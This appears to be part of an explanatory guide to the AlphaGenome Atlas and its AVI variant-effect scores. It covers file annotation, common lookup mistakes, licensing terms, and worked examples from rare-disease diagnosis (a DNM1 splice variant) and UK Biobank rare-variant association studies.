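This assumes that the AVI scores are in a tab-separated table with those six columns, compressed with bgzip and indexed with tabix, two companion programs to bcftools. The header file defines the two new fields. Listing REF and ALT makes bcftools match the letters as well as the position, so a G>T variant can't receive the score for G>A.

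4. Keep the variants worth a closer look. For example, this command selects those in the top 1% of all possible SNVs:

```
bcftools view -i 'INFO/AVI_PHRED>=20' scored.vcf.gz
```

5. For the variants that remain, get the attributions from the third bulk file and the individual tracks from the API.

The last filter also removes every variant without a score. This includes the indels, because the three bulk files cover only SNVs. A typical genome has hundreds of thousands of indels, so researchers should set them aside before filtering and score the plausible ones with the live model. They should never replace a missing score with zero, because that would put an unscored variant at the bottom of the ranking.

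Many labs already annotate their files with Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor (VEP), which supplies three of AVI's inputs. There are plans to add AVI scores to VEP, which would let these labs see the scores next to the affected gene and any change to the protein. VEP installations without AVI support can still read the scores from a local file through the custom annotation option.

### Common mistakes

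The most dangerous mistakes produce a believable number. A lookup that fails at least tells the researcher that something is wrong.

#### The wrong genome version

The Atlas uses only hg38 positions. In hg19, rs6983267 is at position 128,413,305 of chromosome 8, about a million letters from its hg38 position. If someone enters the hg19 position, the query looks up an unrelated piece of DNA, and if that position also has a G, it returns a G>T score for the wrong variant.

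Comparing the reference letter with hg38 catches most genome-version errors for a single variant and reliably catches them for a whole file. Almost all the reference letters in a file should match if the version is right, but only about a quarter will match by chance if it is wrong. Checking a hundred variants is enough to tell the difference.

The live model offers less protection, because it gives no error message for a variant from the wrong genome version. According to Google DeepMind, the model's `predict_variant` function doesn't require the reference letter to match the genome. It inserts whatever letters the user provides and returns a prediction, which is useful for studying a person whose DNA differs from the reference.

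Google DeepMind recommends UCSC LiftOver for converting positions between genome versions. The two versions have different letters in a few places, so you may need to swap the reference and alternate letters after converting.

#### Swapped letters

Many genetic studies list an "effect allele" and an "other allele" instead of a reference and an alternate letter. The effect allele can be either one. For rs6983267, the reference letter, G, is associated with a higher risk of colorectal cancer. A researcher who assumes the risk letter is the alternate would search for T>G, which isn't in the Atlas.

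The AVI score of 0.570 is for the change from G to T, and T is the letter with the lower cancer risk. So even if the score turns out to be high, it would suggest that the choice of letter matters at this position, not that T is harmful.

Swapping the reference and alternate letters in the live model reverses the comparison, so signed scores change sign and a predicted fall in binding becomes a rise. Splicing and contact map scores stay the same because they record only the size of a change.

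Some files also report letters from the opposite DNA strand, where G pairs with C and T with A. G>T then appears as C>A, and the mismatch with the reference is easy to spot. But A>T appears as T>A, which is also how it would appear if the file had swapped the two alleles. A researcher needs allele frequencies or the study's documentation to tell which happened.

#### Positions off by one

AlphaGenome's software numbers variant positions from one, as in VCF files, but numbers interval positions from zero and excludes the end position. The interval from 127,401,059 to 127,401,060 therefore contains only the DNA letter at variant position 127,401,060.

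The mistake usually happens when someone copies an interval's start position into a variant query, which then returns the letter next to the one they wanted. The two letters may have quite similar AVI scores, particularly if they are in the same binding site, so the result won't necessarily look odd.

LiftOver is a common source of this error because it often works with BED files, which count from zero. For rs6983267, the hg19 input line has a start of 128,413,304 and an end of 128,413,305. The output line has a start of 127,401,059 and an end of 127,401,060. A variant query uses the end position, 127,401,060.

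Counting from zero makes long scans simpler. If one scan ends at 127,410,000, the next can start at the same position without an overlap or a gap.

#### Mixed scales

Cutoffs for PHRED scores and raw scores are not interchangeable. A raw score of 20 would correspond to near-certainty that a variant belongs in the "impactful" training group, so a filter for raw scores above 20 would probably return an empty file. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the patient has no variants of interest. Conversely, applying a raw-score cutoff of 0.5 to PHRED scores would keep 89% of all possible SNVs. Column names such as `AVI_RAW` and `AVI_PHRED`, rather than just `AVI`, help to prevent both errors.

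Mismatched chromosome names are less harmful because the error is easy to notice. DeepMind's software uses "chr8," but some VCF files use just "8." With those files, no variant gets a score, so the score column is completely empty.

### Who may use the data

Different parts of AlphaGenome have different terms:

| Part | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Code of the Python package | Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use |
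| Documentation and examples | Creative Commons Attribution license, which also allows commercial use |
| Results from the API, and Atlas scores | Non-commercial research only; no training of machine learning models; no clinical decisions |
| Downloaded model and its output | Non-commercial use by or for non-commercial organizations |
| Model on Google Cloud | Available to commercial users |

The open license on the Python package doesn't cover the predictions the package retrieves. A company may build the code into its own software, but it needs separate permission to use the predictions.

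Google DeepMind's FAQs apply the restrictions to "AlphaGenome Atlas scores" in general, although the AVI download reportedly has a more permissive license than the rest of the Atlas. Anyone who plans to rely on this exception should read the license that comes with the file and ask DeepMind if it conflicts with the FAQs.

The terms ban using the scores for clinical decisions, so a doctor may not diagnose or treat a patient based on them. A research team can still use them to choose which variants to test in the laboratory. The ban on training also affects academic groups, because many variant predictors combine older scores, much as AVI builds on AlphaMissense. A university lab would break the terms by training a new predictor with AVI as an input, even if it released the predictor for free.

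DeepMind doesn't explain the training ban in its FAQs, but one likely reason is that thousands of predictions for each of 9 billion variants would be excellent data for training a copy of AlphaGenome. DeepMind built AlphaGenome in a similar way, by training a student model on the predictions of teacher models.

#### Commercial access

Google DeepMind promised a commercial service when it launched the Atlas, but the company's FAQs, which already cover AlphaGenome 2, do not mention it. The FAQs refer commercial users to the AlphaGenome model on Google Cloud and give an email address for inquiries.

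The AlphaGenome model is only a partial substitute for the Atlas. Companies can run it through Google Cloud on rented hardware, such as Nvidia A100 or H100 chips with 80 GB of memory. At one second per variant, a company could score 1,000 candidates in about 17 minutes on one H100, but all 4.5 million variants in a genome would take 52 days. It would also get only AlphaGenome's separate predictions, without the AVI score, which comes from the smaller second model.

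#### The dispute over openness

The main argument for opening the Atlas further is that DeepMind already lets anyone, including companies, use the protein structures in its AlphaFold Database as long as they give credit. Commercial users have to license the Atlas, a difference that Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* points out. DeepMind often compares the two databases, so it's natural to ask why the newer one is more restricted.

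Another argument is that AlphaGenome and the AVI score both depend on public data, and governments and charities paid much of the cost of collecting it. Companies also develop most new drugs and many genetic tests, so restrictions on companies could delay the medical benefits.

Google DeepMind says it is important for the Atlas's knowledge to be widely available, and presents the free website and the planned Google Cloud service as the way to do this. Charging companies could help pay for storing and serving a petabyte of data. The terms aren't unusual for the field, since CADD and SpliceAI's precomputed scores are also free for non-commercial use and require a license for commercial use.

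For academic researchers who want to look up variants, the Atlas is about as accessible as the AlphaFold Database. It is more restrictive if they want to build something from the data, because they can't train a predictor on the scores, include them in a database that companies may use freely, or download the tracks in bulk. A commercial service on Google Cloud would help companies but wouldn't remove these limits for academics.

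## Finding the cause of an unsolved rare disease

Genome sequencing often fails to explain a rare disease. Pagnamenta and colleagues (2023) searched for every type of variant in 122 cases and reached a diagnosis in 43 of them, or 35%. In many of the other cases, the cause may well be in the data, among the patient's millions of variants. Geneticists usually look for one variant if a single faulty copy of a gene can cause the disease, or two if both copies have to be faulty.

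### Where AVI fits in the search

Variants that cause severe disease stay rare, so geneticists start by discarding every variant above a chosen frequency in databases such as gnomAD. This removes most of the patient's variants, but tens of thousands of rare ones can remain.

Inheritance is a stronger filter if the parents' DNA is available. When both parents are healthy, the cause may be a new ("de novo") variant that neither parent carries, and a child typically has fewer than a hundred of those. The child may also have inherited a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent. Geneticists also check whether a gene already has a known link to the patient's symptoms.

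*Expanding the Genomic Spectrum of NHLRC2-Associated FINCA Disease*, a 2026 case report, shows how the filters work together. An infant with signs of FINCA, a severe inherited disease, had a known harmful variant in one copy of the gene *NHLRC2*. The geneticists needed to find a second variant, in the copy from the other parent. They chose one 6,863 letters inside an intron because it was rare, it came from that parent, and AlphaGenome, SpliceAI and Pangolin predicted that it would affect splicing. They had no laboratory test of this effect, so it remains a prediction.

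AVI is most useful when the list of variants is still too long to read after the frequency and inheritance filters. A geneticist can look at every variant if only 70 new ones remain, but when the parents' DNA is missing and 20,000 remain, the order in which they are reviewed matters a great deal. AVI can't replace checking variants against the patient's symptoms, because a variant has the same score whether the patient has epilepsy or kidney disease.

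Laura Covill, a geneticist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, describes first using the precomputed AVI scores to pick out priorities from millions of variants, then opening the Atlas to view the predicted effects of individual variants (第一财经, *一口气算完90亿种DNA变化，谷歌用AI破解罕见病*, 2026, a Chinese business news report).

### A false splice site in *DNM1*

Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues used AVI to re-examine unsolved cases from the GREGoR Consortium, a research group that studies unexplained genetic disorders. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe brain disorder with seizures. AVI led the team to a variant in *DNM1*, the gene for dynamin 1. Nerve cells use this protein to pinch off small pieces of membrane, which they must do to keep sending signals.

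Kahn reports that splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's AVI score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a form of the gene found only in the brain, which makes the protein 13 amino acids longer.

The variant is almost certainly chr9:128225994 G>A. Switzerland Omics gives it as an example from the Atlas preprint, and its position fits the predicted effect exactly. The variant database page *9-128225994-G-A*, from GeneBe, places it 41 letters before an exon in one form of *DNM1*. Introns nearly always end in the letters AG, and the exon starts at the next letter. Changing this G to an A creates a new AG if the following letter is a G. The exon would then start 39 letters, or 13 codons, early. GeneBe also lists a Pangolin prediction of a new splice site at that position, two letters after the variant.

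An earlier patient's variant confirms that the letter after the GREGoR variant is a G. *A deep intronic variant in DNM1 in a patient with developmental and epileptic encephalopathy* (Harms, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) describes this earlier variant, which is five letters away and also creates a false splice site. Its entry in the public database LOVD, *Variant #0000908423* (2022), lists the 15 amino acids it adds to the protein. The third is glycine, whose codons all begin with GG, and its codon starts at the position of the GREGoR variant.

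A third variant, in LOVD's *Variant #0000904730* (2022), has the same kind of effect even closer to the exon:

| Change | Letters before the exon | Letters added to the RNA | Amino acids added |
|---|---|---|---|
| C>G (Harms and colleagues) | 46 | 45 | 15 |
| G>A (GREGoR patient) | 41 | 39 | 13 |
| G>A (LOVD) | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Geneticists already knew that false splice sites in this part of *DNM1* could be harmful. AVI helped the GREGoR team notice another one in a patient whose earlier tests had not led to a diagnosis.

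#### Why it was easy to miss

The exon, called 10a, is present in only some forms of the gene's RNA, and Harms and colleagues found that their variant affects only those forms. The standard form, which many programs use by default, doesn't include exon 10a. Relative to that form, the GREGoR variant is 1,605 letters from the nearest preceding exon and looks like any other change deep inside an intron.

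RNA sequencing can often reveal a splicing error directly, but the test on the patient's blood was inconclusive because blood cells make little RNA that includes this segment of *DNM1*. Suppose a blood sample yields only four RNA molecules that include the exon, and half of such molecules in the body have the error. The chance that all four look normal is one in 16. If the sample yields no such molecules, the test provides no evidence about the variant. A brain tissue sample would have been much more informative, but doctors rarely have a reason to take one.

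General scores didn't help much either. GeneBe lists a CADD score of 14 for the variant, roughly the top 4% of all possible SNVs, so someone working down a list ordered by CADD could easily have stopped before reaching it. Its AVI score is 25, or about the top 0.3%.

### Testing the prediction in cells

The researchers tested the prediction with the *DNM1* screen mentioned earlier. They put its 796 variants, spread over 265 letters, into five cell lines and measured how often the cells used the alternative splice sites. There are 795 possible SNVs in 265 letters, so the screen covered more or less all of them. It confirmed the false splice site, and Google DeepMind says it also found nearby variants with similar effects. If another patient has one of those variants, a geneticist can now check its measured effect as well as its predicted one.

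The screen also allowed a comparison of splicing predictors. The scores are AUPRC, the measure of ranking quality from earlier sections:

| Predictor | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, merged splicing score | 0.943 |
| AVI, splicing attribution | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

All four did very well, and the gap between first and last is 0.004, so a few borderline measurements could change the order. The 796 variants also come from one short region, and many of the harmful ones probably disturb the same few splice sites, so they amount to far fewer than 796 independent tests.

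*Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* (2026) found the reverse order in a different set of genes, using variants from patients with inherited retinal diseases. Pangolin scored 0.962, SpliceAI 0.953 and AlphaGenome 0.944 on AUROC, a related measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The test included only seven harmful variants, so these scores don't show which tool is best either.

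AlphaGenome probably wasn't needed to find the *DNM1* variant. Pangolin gave it a high score, 0.77, for a new splice site, so a geneticist who had run Pangolin on every rare intronic variant would probably have seen it. The advantage of AVI is that the geneticist doesn't have to suspect a splicing problem beforehand, because the attributions point to it.

### From a prediction to "likely pathogenic"

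Kahn reports that the variant's classification changed to "likely pathogenic" after the experiments. This is the second highest of the five classes clinical geneticists use, and by convention it means they are at least 90% sure the variant causes disease.

Geneticists classify a variant by combining several kinds of evidence under guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. GeneBe uses a points-based version of these guidelines, which adds points for evidence that the variant is harmful and subtracts points for evidence that it isn't. A total of 0 to 5 means "uncertain significance," 6 to 9 means "likely pathogenic," and 10 or more means "pathogenic."

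GeneBe's automatic classification of the *DNM1* variant shows how wrong the result can be when no person checks it. The variant gets 2 points because nobody in gnomAD has it, then loses 4 because BayesDel, a general predictor, rates it as harmless. The total of −2 makes it "likely benign." The calculation doesn't include the Pangolin or AVI scores, although both appear on the same page. The two laboratories that had submitted the variant to ClinVar classified it as uncertain.

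The experiment mattered so much because, under the guidelines, a computer prediction of a splicing effect usually adds only 1 point, while a good laboratory test can add 4. In a rough recount that replaces the BayesDel result with the splicing prediction, the total is 3, which is still "uncertain." Adding the laboratory test raises it to 7, or "likely pathogenic." The GREGoR team may have weighed the evidence differently, but no reasonable count would reach "likely pathogenic" with the prediction and no laboratory test.

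The laboratory test shows only that the variant changes splicing. Linking the variant to the patient's illness also depends on what geneticists already knew about *DNM1*. Other variants in the gene cause the same kind of epilepsy, including the two nearby ones that lengthen the protein. Dynamin 1 molecules assemble into larger structures to work, so an abnormal molecule can interfere with normal ones, and one faulty copy of the gene can be enough to cause disease. If AVI had picked out an equally strong splicing variant in a gene with no known link to the brain, the team would have had to do much more work to connect it to the illness.

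According to Kahn, the Atlas preprint describes the predictions as only part of the evidence for a diagnosis. Agentpedia reports that Martin Kircher of the Max Delbrück Centre, who helped to create CADD, told *Nature* that the Atlas will not replace experiments or the assessment of individual cases.

### How often AVI finds the cause

One success doesn't show how well the method works in general, because the researchers could choose which case to present. Cheng and colleagues also tested AVI and CADD on GREGoR cases that geneticists had already solved. AVI ranked the known causal variant among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD.

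Kahn gives these percentages without the number of cases. If both refer to the same cases, there must have been at least 88, the smallest number that produces both percentages after rounding. With 88 cases, AVI would have succeeded in 26 and CADD in 11, with 95% confidence intervals of about 21% to 40% for AVI and 7% to 21% for CADD. So AVI is probably a good deal better than CADD at this task, though it may not be 2.4 times better.

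Using solved cases could affect the result in either direction. Geneticists have used CADD for years, so it may have helped solve some of these cases, which would favor CADD. But solved cases are likely to be easier than unsolved ones, so both tools may do worse on new patients.

The percentages also depend on how many variants remained in each list before the ranking. Reaching the top 50 is much harder among 100,000 variants than among 500. A laboratory with strict filters could do far better than 29.5%, and one that ranks whole genomes could do worse.

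#### The 70% that AVI missed

In about 70% of the solved cases, a geneticist who read only the top 50 variants would have missed the cause. Reading further down the list would find some of these causes. But many variants near the top have nothing to do with the disease. Healthy people carry dozens of variants that disable a gene, often in only one copy, and these can get very high AVI scores.

Information about the patient can remove many of these. Suppose the causal variant ranks 800th, but only 5% of the variants above it are in genes that fit the symptoms. Filtering for those genes would move it to about 40th.

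In a competition described by Stenton and colleagues (2024), teams tried to find the causal variants in families with rare diseases, including 14 families that already had a diagnosis. The best teams found the cause in up to 13 of those 14 by looking for rare variants that seemed harmful and followed the right inheritance pattern. The competition used different patients and a different test, so its result isn't directly comparable with 29.5%, but it suggests that AVI works much better as one step in a search than on its own.

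Other causes will be missing from the list however long it is. Pagnamenta and colleagues considered 47 cases solved, including some with newly proposed disease genes. Structural, splice-site and deep intronic variants contributed to 20 of the 47. AVI can help with the splicing variants, but the Atlas has no scores for structural variants, such as the loss of a whole exon.

Predictors also miss some splicing variants. In the retinal disease comparison, three of the ten confirmed harmful variants had SpliceAI scores of 0.01 or less, even though experiments had shown that they disrupt splicing. These variants may damage sequences that help cells use existing splice sites, and probably don't create a strong new one. A low splicing score therefore doesn't rule out a variant, and a geneticist who suspects a particular gene may still want to test the patient's RNA.

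Better scores for non-coding DNA may also help solve fewer cases than its share of the genome suggests. Martin-Geary and Whiffin searched promoters and untranslated regions (the parts of a gene's RNA that don't code for protein) in people with rare diseases. They reported twelve variants of interest, ten of them in genes that closely matched the patient's symptoms. Six were new findings. Across all the patients, however, potentially harmful variants in these regions were not significantly more common than expected, and they concluded that adding the regions to routine testing was unlikely to greatly increase the number of diagnoses.

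## Grouping rare variants in population studies

Population geneticists compare thousands of people to find stretches of DNA that affect a trait, such as the level of a protein in the blood. Rare variants are hard to study this way because each has so few carriers. In *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants*, 99.6% of the 12.3 million coding variants had a frequency below 1%. If three people in a study carry a variant and all three have low levels of a protein, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

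Researchers therefore group the rare variants from one gene or region and test them together. *Rare variant contribution to human disease in 281,104 UK Biobank exomes* reports 1,703 links that such tests detected between genes and yes-or-no traits, such as having a disease. Testing each variant separately would have missed 83% of these links.

Grouping rare variants is easier in coding DNA, where the gene defines the group and the codon table shows which variants are likely to disrupt the protein. Non-coding DNA has no clear boundaries for defining groups, and most variants in any stretch of it probably have no effect.

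### How harmless variants hide a signal

Suppose 20 people in a large study carry variants that lower a protein by 1.5 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people normally differ. A simple test multiplies the carriers' average difference by the square root of their number:

z = 1.5 × √20 = 6.7

This corresponds to a P value of 2 × 10^-11, the probability of a difference at least this large if the variants had no effect. The table shows the result when the group also includes people who carry only harmless variants from the same region.

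| Carriers of harmless variants | Average difference (SD) | z | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.7 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| 60 | 0.375 | 3.4 | 8 × 10^-4 |
| 180 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.03 |

The effect on the original 20 people is the same in every row. But a study that tests many regions needs a very strict significance threshold, or chance would produce hits. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions* (Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues, 2025) required a P value below 8.71 × 10^-9 for groups of variants, which only the first row meets.

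A filter can help even if it makes mistakes. Suppose it removes all but two of the 180 carriers of harmless variants, but also removes half of the 20 carriers whose variants have an effect. The P value falls from 0.03 to about 1.5 × 10^-5, which is still above the significance threshold.

### Burden, SKAT and ACAT

The calculation above is a simple burden test. It assumes that all the variants in a group shift the trait in the same direction by about the same amount, so it works best when nearly all of them affect the trait.

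SKAT allows variants to act in different directions. Suppose two variants have 10 carriers each, and one raises the protein's level by 1.5 SD while the other lowers it by 1.5 SD. The carriers' differences add up to +15 for the first variant and −15 for the second. A burden test adds these totals and gets zero. SKAT squares them first and gets 225 + 225 = 450, when chance alone would give about 20. However, SKAT is weaker than a burden test if many variants all act in the same direction.

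ACAT-V suits groups in which only a few variants affect the trait. It calculates a P value for each variant and combines them so that the smallest dominate. If one variant out of 100 has a P value of 10^-10 and the rest show no association, the combined value is about 10^-8. The other 99 variants weaken the result only to a limited extent, but at least one variant needs a strong signal of its own. Researchers who don't know which assumption fits can use ACAT-O, which combines all three tests.

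In the 2025 study, Hawkes and colleagues found 357 independent non-coding groups associated with blood proteins. The burden test gave the strongest result for only 10 (2.8%), compared with 38.6% of coding groups. They concluded that non-coding groups probably mix variants with opposite effects and include many with no effect, and that better annotation would reveal more associations.

### Filtering the groups with the Atlas

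Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter, who led that study and is a co-author of the Atlas preprint, tried this with the Atlas. According to Switzerland Omics, the analysis covered 2,028 blood proteins in up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants and used only variants with a frequency below 0.1%. It started from conventional non-coding groups, kept only the variants in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI predictions, and ran the same four tests as before.

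Precomputed scores make it practical to group rare variants. The 2025 study drew its groups from 182 million of them, far too many to score through the API. AlphaGenome 2's published scores can't replace the Atlas for this purpose because they cover only common variants.

Filtering with the Atlas produced 22% more independent non-coding associations. An association is independent if it remains after the analysis accounts for the other associated groups of variants. When a stricter analysis also adjusted for single variants already known to affect the proteins, 241 groups remained, of which 177 (73%) came from Atlas filters.

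The 22% is the better measure of what the Atlas added. When several overlapping groups had a signal, the 2025 study attributed it to the strongest one. If the new analysis did the same, many of the 177 groups could have unfiltered versions that were also significant but weaker.

Other filters had added less. In the 2025 study, 18 of the 357 groups reached significance only with a filter for conserved positions, and 16 only with a filter based on JARVIS, an older score for non-coding variants. Together, these filters raised the total by about 11%. The comparison with the Atlas's 22% is rough because the two analyses used different sets of proteins.

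With Atlas filtering, more of the strongest results also came from burden tests and SKAT, and fewer from ACAT-V. This would be expected if the filtered groups contained a higher proportion of variants that affect the trait.

#### The *PLA2G7* example

*PLA2G7* is the gene for a blood enzyme that Google DeepMind describes as linked to aging. The analysis tested rare variants in a region upstream of the gene:

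| Filter | Variants in the group | Strongest test | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10^-8 |
| JARVIS | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10^-11 |
| AVI, top 1% | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10^-13 |

The unfiltered group narrowly missed the significance threshold. Carriers of the four variants that AVI kept had protein levels 1.73 SD lower on average. A drop of that size would move someone from the median to about the 4th percentile of the population.

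The result depends on very few people. A P value of 1.74 × 10^-13 corresponds to a z of about 7.4, so the formula from the dilution example gives (7.4 / 1.73)² ≈ 18 carriers among some 54,000 participants. The true number may be lower, because adjusting for age, sex and other variants reduces the random variation in protein levels. The effect of 1.73 SD may also be an overestimate, because effects tend to look larger in the study that discovers them than in later ones.

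The association was already significant with JARVIS, so the Atlas wasn't needed to find it. The Atlas helped by cutting the list from 33 variants to four, few enough for a laboratory to test one by one. But JARVIS's filter kept 6% of the variants and AVI's kept less than 1%, so the comparison isn't quite even. A stricter JARVIS cutoff might have done better too.

#### *EGLN1* and body mass index

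Google DeepMind also highlights *EGLN1*, the gene for a protein that helps cells sense oxygen. It says Hawkes pinpointed regulatory variants that affect the protein's level in the blood, but gives no effect size or P value.

Hawkes then applied the top-1% filter to hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in UK Biobank and found 19 regions linked to body mass index (BMI). These regions are harder to interpret than the protein results. A variant near *PLA2G7* that changes the level of the PLA2G7 protein probably acts through that gene, but BMI depends on many genes and tissues, as well as on diet and other habits. Researchers therefore can't tell from the association which gene or tissue is involved.

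Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas, identifying genetic regions* reports that the protein or BMI results have been replicated in other people. Both describe the BMI regions as a guide for further research, which seems right for now.

The BMI regions should be easier to check than the protein regions. In earlier work on height, BMI and waist-hip ratio, Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) used 447,461 UK Biobank participants for discovery and 225,515 people in the American program All of Us for replication. The researchers in the 2025 protein study could not attempt replication because they had no access to similar data elsewhere. Hawkes, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) replicated a non-coding group near the gene *HMGA1* that contains variants associated with being 5 cm taller.

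### Does a stronger association confirm the mechanism?

A stronger association is good evidence that the filter kept a higher proportion of variants that affect the trait. But as Switzerland Omics also argues, it doesn't show that AlphaGenome correctly predicted how those variants act.

JARVIS relies on constraint, which is how much less variation a stretch of DNA has than expected, and doesn't predict what a variant does in a cell. Yet it improved the *PLA2G7* P value about 300-fold, and AVI improved it about a further 200-fold. AVI includes two measures of conservation, and its training labels came from how common variants are, so it could pick out important positions even where AlphaGenome's predictions were wrong about the tissue or process. Comparing AVI with a version that uses only the conservation inputs would show how much the molecular predictions add.

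The result also does not show that each of the four variants has an effect. If four of the 18 carriers had a harmless variant, the other 14 would need levels only 2.2 SD lower on average to produce the same result.

Alternatively, the real cause may be a different nearby variant that the carriers also share. The 2025 study guarded against this by adjusting for common variants linked to the protein and for all coding variants in its gene. But it couldn't adjust for variants that the sequencing had missed. The gene *CD177*, for example, had 49 apparently independent signals and almost no usable sequence over one of its exons. For this and related reasons, the researchers kept only 1,026 of 2,891 proteins for their main analysis. The Atlas analysis covered 2,028, so unless the sequence data had improved, it probably includes some that would have failed the earlier check. It makes sense to check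 a gene's sequencing coverage before following up its association.

For *PLA2G7*, a researcher could first look up the four variants' RNA-seq scores in the Atlas. If AlphaGenome predicts lower expression of *PLA2G7* in cells that make the enzyme, the prediction agrees with the blood measurements. The researcher could then introduce each variant into such cells and measure the gene's activity. A predicted rise in expression, or no change, would suggest that AVI selected the right variants based on incorrect predicted effects.

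### Do extra filters produce false positives?

Each new filter creates another version of every group to test, and more tests make a false positive more likely. Choosing the filter after seeing the results would increase that risk much more. There are about 3 billion ways to pick four variants out of 526, so a search through all of them could produce a very small P value by chance. AVI avoids this problem because its developers trained it without using anyone's protein levels.

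The extra tests probably produce few false positives. The 2025 study set its threshold by testing 20 randomly generated traits and taking the smallest P value, so a scan of the whole genome should produce a false hit for roughly one random trait in 20. For each protein, however, the study searched only about 2 million letters around the gene, so 2,028 searches cover about 4 billion letters, or 1.4 genomes. That gives an expected 0.07 false positives. Even if the Atlas filters multiplied the number of effective tests by ten, the expected number would be below one, compared with 241 reported groups.

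This estimate assumes that the new analysis used a similar threshold and search area, and that the P values are accurate for groups with very few carriers. Researchers can check the P values by shuffling the genetic data among participants, which breaks any real link with the trait, and rerunning the tests. *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* includes such a check. The BayesRVAT method is also an alternative to filtering, because it learns from the data how much weight to give each annotation.

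A 1% cutoff can also discard variants that matter. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* questions whether raw AlphaGenome scores are comparable across the genome, as a single cutoff requires. Since AlphaGenome underestimates distant enhancers, a uniform cutoff will probably remove too many of the variants in them. A region that loses its signal after filtering may still be important, so the unfiltered test is worth keeping as well.

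Researchers who build their own groups from the bulk AVI file will also leave out indels, which make up about 9% of the SNVs and indels reported in *The sequences of 150,119 genomes in the UK Biobank*.

### Do the results apply to other ancestries?

The main discoveries in the 2025 study came from 46,362 people of European ancestry. The study included only about 1,000 participants each of South Asian and African ancestry. A group that size would carry about two copies of a variant with a frequency of 0.1%, far too few for most rare-variant tests.

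In the single-variant results, effect sizes had a correlation of 0.80 between the European and South Asian groups and 0.66 between the European and African groups. This is some evidence that the underlying biology is shared, but the rare variants often differ between populations. The four *PLA2G7* variants may be absent in many populations, where other variants could disrupt the same piece of DNA. A useful replication would therefore apply the same filter to the same region rather than require the same four variants.

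The Atlas analysis may have included people of all ancestries, since 54,189 is the total number of participants with approved protein data. Combining ancestry groups adds carriers but can also create false associations. If a variant is more common in one group, and that group has lower levels of a protein for unrelated reasons, the variant can appear to cause the lower levels. The 2025 study corrected for this with 40 measures of genetic ancestry. Such corrections can be less reliable for very rare variants, which may come from a single extended family or a small area.

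### Independent uses since the launch

Lim (2026), published in *GIA* in September, studied epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from DNA methylation at selected sites. Lim cites the Atlas but describes scoring the variants with the AlphaGenome model in the methods. All the scored variants were single-nucleotide variants, so the Atlas could have supplied similar predictions.

Lim collected 3,837 sites from 13 clocks and found that inherited variants often influence these sites. Among the clock sites that could be matched with similar sites not used by the clocks, 62.7% had a known genetic influence in blood, compared with 39.6% of the unused sites. Lim then took the 15 variants with the strongest links to sites shared by five or more clocks and compared their AlphaGenome scores with those of 15 matched variants. None of ten summary scores differed significantly between the two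 sets after correction for multiple testing. With only 15 variants in each set, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

One variant, rs10190186 in the gene *FHL2*, stood out. AlphaGenome predicted that it would roughly triple the DNase-seq signal in one type of blood-forming cell and raise the gene's RNA by about 35%. The variant is also associated with higher methylation at two nearby clock sites. But AlphaGenome doesn't predict methylation, and Lim didn't test whether the variant changes people's estimated age, so the variant is a candidate for further study.

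The ARGUS researchers queried the Atlas for the colorectal cancer variant rs6983267. Their own model predicted that the variant strengthens binding of the transcription factor KLF6, raising the predicted probability of binding from 0.596 to 0.915. The Atlas and a comparison with KLF6's known motif both predicted weaker binding. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* does not resolve the disagreement because the database of binding experiments that the team used has no KLF6 result for this variant.

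## Checking whether a prediction can be trusted

The Atlas predicts that rs6983267 weakens KLF6 binding, while the ARGUS model predicts that the variant strengthens it. Only a measurement could show which is right, and most variants have none. Without one, a researcher has to judge a prediction by how accurate the Atlas has been on similar variants. It has been much more accurate near splice sites, for example, than in distant enhancers.

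### ClinVar results by class of variant

Cheng and colleagues tested how well AVI separates the variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic from those it lists as benign. Agentpedia gives the preprint's results as AUPRC, the measure of ranking quality from earlier sections:

| Class of variant | AVI | Best rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 | GPN-Star-V |
| Synonymous (coding, but the protein stays the same) | 0.57 | 0.35 | CADD |
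| 3′ untranslated (in the RNA after the protein code) | 0.50 | 0.18 | GPN-Star-M |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 | GPN-Star-V |
| 5′ untranslated (in the RNA before the protein code) | 0.26 | 0.27 | GPN-Star-V |

GPN-Star is a family of models that compare the genomes of many species to learn which DNA letters evolution tends to preserve. AVI has a large lead in three classes of variants and a small lead for protein-altering variants, where older tools were already good. It has no lead for 5′ untranslated variants.

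The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because AUPRC depends on the share of harmful variants in the test. AUPRC combines precision (the share of flagged variants that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful variants the tool flags). Ranking variants at random would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful ones. So an AUPRC of 0.26 would be no better than guessing if a quarter of the variants were harmful, but quite good if only 1% were.

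Suppose a tool always flags 80% of harmful variants and 2% of harmless ones. Its precision in a set of 10,000 variants still varies enormously:

| Harmful variants in the set | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 500 | 400 | 190 | 68% |
| 50 | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 on average | 200 | 0.4% |

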